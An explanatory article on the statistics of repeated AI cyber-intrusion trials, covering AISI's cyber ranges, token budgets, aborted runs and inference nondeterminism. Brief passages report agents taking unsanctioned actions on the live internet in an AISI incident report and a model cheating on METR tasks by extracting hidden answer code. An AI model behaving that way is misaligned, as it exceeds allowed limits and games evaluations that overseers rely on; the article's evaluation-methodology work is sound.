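# Separating environment variance from model variance in repeated AI intrusion trials

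## Cyber ranges, runs and full-chain success

Repeated intrusion trials test whether an AI system can break into a computer network without human help. Evaluators build a simulated network, or cyber range, tell the system to compromise it, and record how far it gets. They then start again from a clean copy, often about ten times. The results frequently vary. A system that takes over the whole network in one attempt may stall halfway through the next, although nobody deliberately changed anything. Governments use the resulting counts to judge what a new model could do in the wrong hands, so it matters what causes the variation and how reliable a figure like "3 out of 10" is.

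Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The most widely quoted counts come from two of its ranges, "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower".

### What a range is

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes cyber ranges as expert-built networks of hosts (computers), services and vulnerabilities, "arranged into sequential attack chains". Each chain begins after the attacker has gained some access to the network. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so any success is against a weakly defended network.

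The older and simpler test is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model connects to a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string of text. Grading is easy, since a program only has to compare two strings. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained why the institute wanted something larger. Capture-the-flag tasks mostly run on Linux, in a handful of containers (lightweight packages of software), and every container can usually reach every other. A real company network mixes operating systems, puts firewalls between its parts and contains plenty of dead ends. A document found in one part may only become useful in another. To imitate this, AISI runs virtual machines (software copies of complete computers) on large physical servers.

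This realism complicates the statistics, because a network of complete machines has many more components that can vary than a single vulnerable server. "The Last Ones" is a range design. A range instance is one deployed copy of a design, started from a defined clean state, and two instances of the same design may behave differently.

### One run of "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 hosts spread over four subnets, which are separate sections of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attack has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these fall into nine milestones, which are scored intermediate points.

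A run is one attempt by one agent on one range instance. The agent consists of a language model, which only produces text, and a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's commands, returns the results, manages the model's input and handles errors. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the original evaluation of the range used a standard "ReAct-style" agent, in which the model alternates between reasoning about its situation and calling a tool. Its tools included those of Kali Linux, an operating system packaged with security-testing software.

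The agent begins inside the network without credentials, according to The Decoder's report *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It then has to survey the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move from host to host and work out how unfamiliar software functions. McFadyen and colleagues describe the objective as extracting sensitive data from a protected internal database, while AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes the chain as ending in full network takeover. Under either description, a full-chain success is a run that completes every required stage and reaches the final objective.

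The evaluators limit each run by a token budget. Tokens are the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. A run of "The Last Ones" may use up to 100 million of them, counting input, output and the model's intermediate reasoning. An agent typically rereads the record of its work at every turn, so if the record stands at 100,000 tokens, about a thousand turns use up the whole budget. A model can also take in only so much text at once. When the record gets too long, the scaffold replaces the earlier turns with a summary that the model has written. This technique is called context compaction, and it means that late in a run the agent works partly from its own summaries.

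During the run, the agent learns whether it has completed the task but gets no signal about partial progress. The run ends when the agent reaches the final objective, the budget runs out, or the evaluators abort it. Each run gets two scores, the number of steps completed (0 to 32) and a yes or no for whether the agent completed the full chain.

The two scores can give different impressions. In AISI's April tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the chain in 3 of 10 runs. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, well short of the 32 needed to finish. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 steps, not far below those failed runs, and never finished.

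### The published counts

"Cooling Tower" models an attack on an industrial control system. With seven steps, it is the shorter of the two ranges, but it was harder to finish. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both failed to solve it, getting stuck in the office IT part of the network before they reached the industrial equipment. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, saved further into the model's development, was the first to solve it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that checkpoint's results and a new figure for GPT-5.5.

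| Range | Model | Full-chain successes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | AISI, April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, earlier figure | 2 of 10 | The Decoder, citing AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | AISI, May 2026 |

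AISI tested a different checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which explains the rise from 3 to 6, but the difference between the two GPT-5.5 figures is unexplained. In its May post, AISI reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 without mentioning the earlier 2 of 10 or stating whether it made ten new runs, marked an old run differently or changed the setup. One weak hint of a change is a chart in the post that, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, labels the OpenAI curve "GPT-5.5-Cyber", although the post's text mentions only GPT-5.5.

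How a reader can use the two figures depends on why they differ. If AISI ran the same agent ten more times under the same conditions, a reader can add the two batches and get 5 successes in 20 runs. If AISI marked an old run differently, there are still only ten runs, and the number of successes depends on the marking rule. If the model or scaffold changed, the figures describe two different agents and should not be added.

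Newer models have since far surpassed these results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved a much harder range in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Each model's completed runs therefore had the same outcome, whereas the counts in the table show the same agent both succeeding and failing on the same range with the same budget.

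### From a count to a success rate

Runs can differ from one another for three reasons. Model variance comes from random sampling and numerical irregularity in the model's outputs. Scaffold variance comes from the software around the model, for example through timeouts and retries. Environment variance comes from differences in how the range behaves between instances or during a run.

A long chain magnifies all of them. Suppose, unrealistically, that each of the 32 steps had the same chance of success and that no step affected another. With a 96.3% chance per step, the agent would complete the full chain about 30% of the time; with 98.4%, it would do so about 60% of the time. On this simple model, the whole improvement between the two Mythos checkpoints amounts to two percentage points per step, and an equally small disturbance can matter just as much. Real steps are much less uniform. AISI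 found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled, so a single hard step can largely determine the outcome.

Evaluators want to know the success rate, which is the probability that a run succeeds for a stated agent, budget and population of range instances. They observe only the number of successes, which varies by chance even when the success rate is fixed. For example, an agent with a true success rate of exactly 30% has only about a 27% chance of succeeding in exactly three of ten runs. It has a 23% chance of two successes, about a 15% chance of five or more, and about a 3% chance of none, which would make it look incapable.

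Variance measures this kind of movement as the average squared distance of a result from its mean. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and the success rate is *p*, the variance of a single run is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time. The proportion of successes in *n* independent runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this is 0.021. Its square root, the standard error, is about 0.145, so an observed proportion will typically differ from the true success rate by about 14 percentage points.

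The variance formula for a single run depends only on *p*. A 30% success rate produces the same variance whether the model's sampling, the scaffold or the network determined which runs failed. A count of 3 successes in 10 runs therefore can't show what caused the failures, and separating the causes requires an experiment designed to do so.

The formula for *n* runs also assumes independence: once the success rate is known, the outcome of one run doesn't help predict the outcome of another. This assumption can fail when, for example, several runs share one faulty copy of the network. It can also fail when one run leaves behind something that a later run uses. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a set of 122 range runs with open internet access in which agents found and used accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left online. Ten runs that influence one another, or that are affected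 by the same chance event, usually provide less information than ten independent runs.

Researchers usually report the remaining uncertainty as a confidence interval, a range of plausible success rates calculated from the data. If the whole experiment were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The intervals are wide when each is based on ten runs.

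### Why evaluators stop at about ten runs

Running the agent more often improves precision, but slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs, such as forty instead of ten.

AISI put the price of one 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a hundred runs of one model on one range would cost about $8,500. Runs of some open-weight models cost less, at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A government institute could afford a few dozen runs of an important model, but time is a tighter limit. Ghanem said that AISI often has only a short window before a model's release to test the model and write up the findings. AISI's *Optimal stopping* adds that evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive while quick release cycles leave less time to run them.

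For Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI had 15 runs of "The Last Ones" up to 10 million tokens, but only five up to the full 100 million. Cutting every run short would save money, but it would change what is being measured, since Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100-million limit. Failures are also the most expensive results to collect, because a successful run can stop early, whereas an agent that keeps trying without success may use its entire token budget.

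In its study of open-weight models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. That yields 350 yes-or-no results per model from at most 875 million tokens. Ten runs of "The Last Ones" can use up to a billion tokens and yield only ten yes-or-no results for the full chain. Counting steps as well as full chains gives more information per run, but the 32 steps are not 32 separate trials, because an agent usually has to complete the early ones before it can try the later ones. A run that stalls at step 11, for example, provides almost no evidence about step 25.

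## What a reported success rate refers to

A success rate is an average over a set of possible runs, so its value depends on which runs are in the set. Evaluators who report 3 successes in 10 runs might be estimating how often the agent would succeed against the particular copy of the network they used, against new copies of the same design, or against company networks of the same general kind. Ten runs can give a fair estimate of one of these rates and almost no information about another.

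### Which networks and which agents

Suppose that one server fails to start in half of all copies of a range and stays down for as long as those copies exist. The agent succeeds in 60% of runs when the server works and in none when it doesn't. If the evaluators use a single copy for every run, the success rate they are measuring is either 60% or 0%, depending on which copy they built. The server's state is then a fixed condition of their experiment. If they build a new copy for each run, the success rate is 30%, and the server is a source of environment variance because it fails in some runs and works in others.

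Let *p*(*r*) be the probability that a given agent with a given budget succeeds on range instance *r*. The success rate for one instance is *p*(*r*). The rate for a design is the average of *p*(*r*) over all instances the build process could produce, and the rate for a class of networks is an average over designs as well.

Most published counts should be used to estimate the success rate on new copies of one network design, since the particular copies tested don't matter after the test. A claim about real company networks needs an average across designs, and for that purpose ten runs on one design are a sample of one network. More runs improve the estimate for that design but don't show how the agent would do on another. "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" are only two designs, far too few to show how much success rates vary between networks, and AISI didn't draw them at random from the networks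 companies use.

Evaluators face the same choice about the agent. If they use one scaffold that stops any command after ten minutes, that limit is a fixed condition. If they want to know what attackers in general could do with the model, they have to consider many scaffolds, and the limit varies between them. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple techniques, so they present their results as a lower bound on what such methods can get out of a model.

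Some evaluators instead report the number of tasks that a model solved at least once. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 medium and hard challenges in its "Atomic" suite at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rates on the Atomic suite, which were 94% in simulated network attacks but only 51% in evasion (avoiding detection). The number of tasks solved at least once also depends on the number of attempts. An agent with a 30% success rate per attempt has a 97% chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts.

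### The budget is part of the definition

A success rate also needs a stated budget. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private cyber tests with much larger limits than evaluators normally allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rates rose for both older and newer models, but the newer ones made better use of the larger budgets. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

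Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the average success rate across AISI's tasks. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points, and the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per run. A government could therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same model depending on which budget was used.

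The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because no rate can exceed 100%. AISI also cautions that its samples are too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that it can't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

On a single range, the success rate can change much more abruptly with the budget than this average suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median was 15.4 hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. If the agent had worked in the same way under a time limit, it would have succeeded in 0 of 12 runs with a limit of five hours and 6 of 12 with a limit of 15.4 hours.

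McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report performance as a function of the computing power used, and that they compare generations of models at matched budgets. Evaluators can draw this curve without extra runs. If they have run an agent up to 100 million tokens, they can check which runs had already succeeded at 10 million or 20 million. This shortcut can mislead if the agent adjusts its behavior to its token limit. The high end of the curve shows what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and the low end shows what almost anyone could.

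Reports have to state the token budget per run, because the same total can describe very different experiments. An agent could use 100 million tokens in one long attempt or in ten attempts of 10 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared such splits on non-cyber tasks and found that shorter parallel attempts helped least when the agent worked in a persistent environment, such as a computer terminal. A cyber range is also persistent, and an agent that restarts on a clean copy loses any access it had gained.

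Whether a trial is limited by time or by tokens also partly determines how much environment variance the evaluators will see. Waiting for a slow server uses up hours but few tokens, so it can turn a success into a failure under a time limit but may make no difference to the outcome under a token budget.

Irregular has proposed cost per success as a guide to choosing a budget. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is very small, because few or no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs runs that have already gone wrong. For AISI's tasks with the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The budget with the lowest cost per success is reasonable for comparing costs, but it may be too small to show the most an agent can do.

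### Zero Energy and its setup error

The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a range that simulates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI deliberately left a weak route for the agent to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy tests whether models can find and exploit a route that nobody planted.

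The fullest press account, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), lists several ways the range is easier or simpler than a real target. The range has automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but less to search through. The agents had no internet access, and AISI tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.

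| Model | Full-chain successes | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs, with one more aborted | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI reports that both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Thesis9 doesn't give the number of Sol's attempts, so it is unclear how strongly its zero successes suggest a low success rate. An agent with a 30% success rate would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, but twelve times in a row only about 1%.

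A misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They still had no login credentials, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. Their success in all twelve runs looks about as conclusive as a small experiment can be, even allowing for statistical uncertainty, but it was achieved with that extra access.

This is a problem of bias, the gap between the average result and the quantity the evaluators want to measure. More runs reduce the variance of an estimate but leave its bias unchanged. If every run has the same error, comparing the runs won't reveal it. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours would take more than four days one after another, so some must have run at the same time, presumably on copies built from the same configuration.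 In that case, every copy would have had the same error.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent would succeed 60% of the time from the intended starting point and 95% of the time with the extra access. The expected squared error of the estimate is the square of the bias plus the variance:

(0.95 − 0.60)² + 0.95 × 0.05/*n*

With 12 runs this comes to about 0.126, which gives a typical error of 35.6 percentage points. With 120 runs the typical error is 35.1 points. Ten times as much testing reduces the error by only half a point, because the extra runs would give the evaluators a very precise success rate for the environment they tested, which isn't the rate they meant to measure.

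What AISI measured is the success rate of each agent from a position of assumed compromise. If an outside attacker must first gain a similar foothold, that attacker's success rate is

P(gains a foothold) × P(completes the chain, given a foothold).

The test provides strong evidence that both Astra models have a high chance of completing an attack once they have a foothold, but it doesn't measure how often they gain one. An agent that gained a foothold in half of its attempts and always finished from there would have a 50% success rate from outside. The chance of finishing might also be somewhat lower in a full attack, because the agent would already have used part of its budget to get in.

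In the next version of the range, AISI plans to test agents that start outside the network separately from agents that start with a foothold. If it also records which outside runs gain a foothold, it can estimate both factors and see whether agents that get in by themselves do as well as those that start inside.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. That is reasonable for the condition it tested, since better prompts or tools could hardly make the models less capable. The description doesn't hold for an attack from outside, because an error that helps the agent can make the measured rate higher than the rate AISI originally wanted to measure. If GPT-5.6 Sol's runs had the same extra access, it failed despite that advantage, so its failures are stronger evidence of a limit at that budget than they would otherwise have been.

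A shared fault can also make an agent look less capable than it is. If a broken service blocks the only route through a range, every run will fail, however good the agent is. This may be the more dangerous error, because repeated failure on a hard range looks plausible. More of the same runs won't reveal the fault, but evaluators can look for it by comparing the network with its specification, reading the agents' command records, or having a human expert attempt the chain.

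### Aborted and invalid runs

AISI started twelve GPT-6 Astra runs, and eleven succeeded. An infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut the last one short. Evaluators can drop such a run, count it as a failure, or repeat it, and the reported success rate may also depend on which they choose.

Dropping the unfinished run gives 11 of 11, a success rate for completed runs only. Counting it as a failure gives 11 of 12, or 92%, which is the success rate of the agent and AISI's infrastructure together. That rate could be useful for planning the next test, but an attacker wouldn't be using AISI's infrastructure. Rerunning it gives either 11 or 12 of 12. This restores the planned number of runs but has the same bias as dropping the run, because in both cases only completed runs count.

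Dropping a run because of a fault is harmless when the fault is equally likely to hit a run that would have succeeded and one that would have failed. This is the case when a copy of the network never starts, since the agent hasn't yet done anything. Dropping runs for later faults is less safe, even if the agent did nothing to cause them, because longer runs are exposed to faults for longer. If faults strike at random about once per hundred hours, they will interrupt about 14% of 15.4-hour runs and 35% of 42.6-hour runs, so a slow agent loses more of its runs than a fast one.

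Failures are also more likely to drop out than successes, because they usually last longer. Imagine an agent that succeeds half the time, taking 20 hours when it succeeds and the full 100 hours allowed when it fails. With the same rate of faults, 1,000 runs would produce about 409 completed successes, 184 completed failures and 407 aborted runs.

| Treatment of aborted runs | GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | Imaginary agent with a true rate of 50% |
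|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 100% | 69% |
| Count them as failures | 92% | 41% |
| Rerun them until they finish | 92% or 100% | 69% |

None of the treatments recovers the imaginary agent's true success rate. A better method counts each aborted run up to the moment it stopped. After 20 hours, about 819 of the 1,000 runs are still going, and half of them succeed at that point, which gives the correct answer of 50%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use when patients leave a study early, is based on this idea. It works if, among runs that have lasted equally long, the aborted ones had the same prospects as the others.

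That condition fails when the agent causes the abort. An aggressive agent may crash a server or overload the network, and if the evaluators drop those runs, they remove a style of attack from the average. The rate could then be too high or too low, depending on how well that style works. If the agent destroyed something it needed, and a real server would also have crashed, the run is a failure. If the simulated server crashed only because of a defect in the range, the evaluators should treat the crash as a range fault and check whether the same defect affected the runs that finished.

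Timeouts need similar care. For their non-cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues reran every attempt in which any call to the model lasted longer than 90 minutes. Such calls are probably rare, but an attempt with more calls is more likely to include one, so the rule could in principle favour attempts with fewer calls.

Runs can also become invalid because the agent breaks the rules. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found that its estimate of how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. If an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping those runs inflates the success rate by removing likely failures. Counting them as successes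 also inflates it, at least as a measure of the intended skill. AISI found unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs in its incident report. A rule written for infrastructure faults would not cover such cases.

Evaluators should therefore fix their rules before the first run. The rules should define when a run begins, for example at the agent's first command, and which faults justify an abort. Someone who doesn't know how far the agent got should then use the infrastructure logs to decide whether a run meets those criteria. Otherwise, evaluators may be tempted to find a technical excuse for a disappointing failure and to accept a success from an equally faulty run. The rules should also limit the number of reruns, give each rerun the full original budget, and treat rule violations separately from infrastructure faults.

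The published result should list every run that started and give the reason for each exclusion. Readers can then calculate the lowest possible rate by counting all the aborted runs as failures and the highest by counting them all as successes. For GPT-6 Astra these rates are 92% and 100%, so the aborted run makes little difference. For the imaginary agent they are 41% and 82%, so the evaluators would need to fix their infrastructure before they could say much about the agent.

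## Randomness from the model and its scaffold

A run of "The Last Ones" can last about a thousand turns. In each turn, the model writes its reply one token at a time, usually sampling each one at random. The scaffold adds variation when it summarizes the record, waits for a tool or retries a failed request. Either source of variation can make the same agent succeed in one run and fail in the next, even if both copies of the target network behave identically.

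### From scores to tokens

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe the process step by step. The model takes in the text so far and calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

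*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. A lower temperature favors the highest-scoring tokens. Take a vocabulary of just three tokens, each of which would begin a different command:

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
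| A | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| B | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| C | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% |

To pick a token, the decoder draws a number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, numbers up to 0.665 select token A, numbers from there to 0.910 select B, and the rest select C, so a draw of 0.8 gives B. At a temperature of 0.5, A's range extends to 0.867, and the same draw gives A. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely tokens (top-k) or just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability (top-p).

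The draws are only pseudo-random, because a fixed procedure generates them from a starting value, the seed. With the same seed and exactly the same probabilities, the decoder would pick the same tokens again. Without a fixed seed, very little randomness is enough to make two runs diverge. If one token has a 99% probability at every step and a single alternative has 1%, two runs pick the same token about 98% of the time, but they have only about a 14% chance of agreeing on 100 tokens in a row.

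At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so software that accepts this setting usually takes the highest-scoring token instead. This method, called greedy decoding, involves no random draw, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different runs

In practice it often doesn't, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the computer adds from left to right, since it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010. A language model performs a huge number of these additions for each token. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

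Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) gives results that match to the last bit, and the calculations that produce a model's output rarely depend on which part finishes first. On these grounds, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects the explanation engineers often gave, that outputs vary because GPUs run thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in any order.

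The company traced the effect mainly to batching. A server processes requests from many users in groups, and the size of the group affects how the GPU's low-level routines, called kernels, split up their sums. The same request can therefore go through slightly different arithmetic at busy and quiet times. The server would give the same answers to an identical group of requests, but a user can't control which other requests are in the group.

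Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

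Besides batching, a different GPU model or software version can also change the arithmetic, even though each may be consistent on its own. *Same Request, Different Answer* (September 2026) examines prefix caching, in which a server saves its calculations for the opening of a text and reuses them. The paper rules out batching by sending each request alone. Reusing saved work still changes how many tokens the server processes at once, and therefore the arithmetic. Caching is attractive for intrusion runs because the agent sends back a growing record at every turn. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 percentage points when only the serving software changed. With a gap that large, evaluators should treat the same model on two serving systems as possibly two different agents.

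These numerical effects don't disappear at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compares several GPUs and batch sizes, finds that numerical noise barely changes token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. Random sampling is already most likely to make two runs diverge at tokens in that middle range, so numerical noise probably adds little to the variance of a success rate estimated at temperature 1. It matters more to someone trying to replay a particular run from its seed.

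### What repeatability costs

Consistent kernels are slower because they can't use some of the shortcuts that make GPUs fast. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a small model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with a first version of the consistent kernels, and 42 seconds after the company improved one of them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. SGLang can also give each request its own seed, which makes sampling repeatable even at temperatures above 0.

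On a shared server, making one user's output repeatable can also slow down other users. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, processed 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the whole group had to use the slower, consistent kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks it in blocks of fixed size and goes back whenever the check gives a different token. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the shape of each calculation fixed, and produces between 15% and 324% more text per second than the consistent-kernel approach. The slowdown from repeatability is therefore shrinking, at least for evaluators who run models on their own machines.

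Repeatability doesn't make a count of successes more informative, though. If the model, the scaffold and the range all behaved identically, ten runs would be ten copies of one run. The count would be 0 of 10 or 10 of 10, even if half of all seeds led to success. A repeatable model does help in investigating differences between runs, because if it always returns the same output for the same input, the first difference must come from the scaffold or the range.

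### Sixty thousand coding attempts

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's results vary when the experimenters change nothing. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent tries to fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the fix. They tested three open-weight models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures (0 and the model's recommended setting). They ran each of the 12 combinations through the whole benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts, 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls.

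Most researchers publish the score from a single run of an agent benchmark. Across ten runs of each combination of model and scaffold, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be due to chance alone.

| Model (recommended temperature) | Scaffold | Tasks solved at recommended temperature | Tasks solved at temperature 0 |
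|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ten passes. Temperature 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six comparisons. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, but ten passes give only a rough estimate of it, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes results less stable. There was no reduction either for the two models that the researchers ran on their own GPUs or for Devstral-2, which they reached through its developer's servers.

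Temperature 0 lowered DeepSWE-preview's mean success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat itself, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, and an agent stuck in a loop would fail more often. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Devstral-2's scores barely changed, but its recommended temperature of 0.2 was already close to 0.

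A spread of a few points is small compared with the uncertainty in a count like 3 out of 10 because each score averages 500 tasks. If the tasks succeed or fail independently within a pass, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies an average variance of about 0.11 per task (500 × 0.015²), so the result of a single task has a standard deviation of about 34 points. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold shows this variation between attempts more directly. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve about 53% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome of more than a third of the tasks depends on the attempt. A range is one long task, so a count of full-chain successes has no other tasks to average over.

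The study doesn't isolate model variance, because the researchers didn't hold the behavior of the tools and the coding environment fixed. But the attempts diverged early, which points to the model, since a difference that appears before the agent has used any tool can't come from a tool's response. With DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent scaffold, half of all pairs of attempts had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1, and by token 56 at temperature 0. Across the study, attempts typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

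### How a small difference grows

A model calculates each token from the text before it, so changing one token can change those that follow. Gond and colleagues measured this by generating 512-token answers to the same requests individually and then in batches. Most pairs of answers matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, most differed again almost immediately.

In a chat, a different token may only change how the model phrases the same point, but an agent acts on what the model writes. Hydari and Iqbal describe two nested loops, one that adds tokens and one that carries out actions. A different token can produce a different command, which returns different information, and the model bases its next decision on that information. In a long task, an early detour also uses up tokens that the agent may need later.

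Two attempts reported by Bjarnason and colleagues show the whole sequence. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, was asked to change how Django, a widely used web framework, handles divided lists of results. The first 93 tokens were the same in both attempts. The model then planned to "search" for the relevant code in the first attempt and to "check" it in the second. In the first, it looked only in the file it predicted would contain the code, and later inserted its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

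The example shows how a change of wording can lead to a different action, but it doesn't prove that the wording decided the outcome, because the two attempts could also have diverged at many later points. To test this, researchers would need to restart the agent many times from each wording and compare the success rates. Most differences in wording probably don't affect the result.

Some early choices can have a large effect on the outcome. For example, an agent might pick at random between two parts of a network to explore first, then succeed 55% of the time after one choice and 5% after the other. Its overall success rate is 30%, so the variance of a single run is 0.21. The first choice accounts for 0.0625 of that, or about 30%. The rest comes from everything that happens afterwards, over perhaps a thousand turns.

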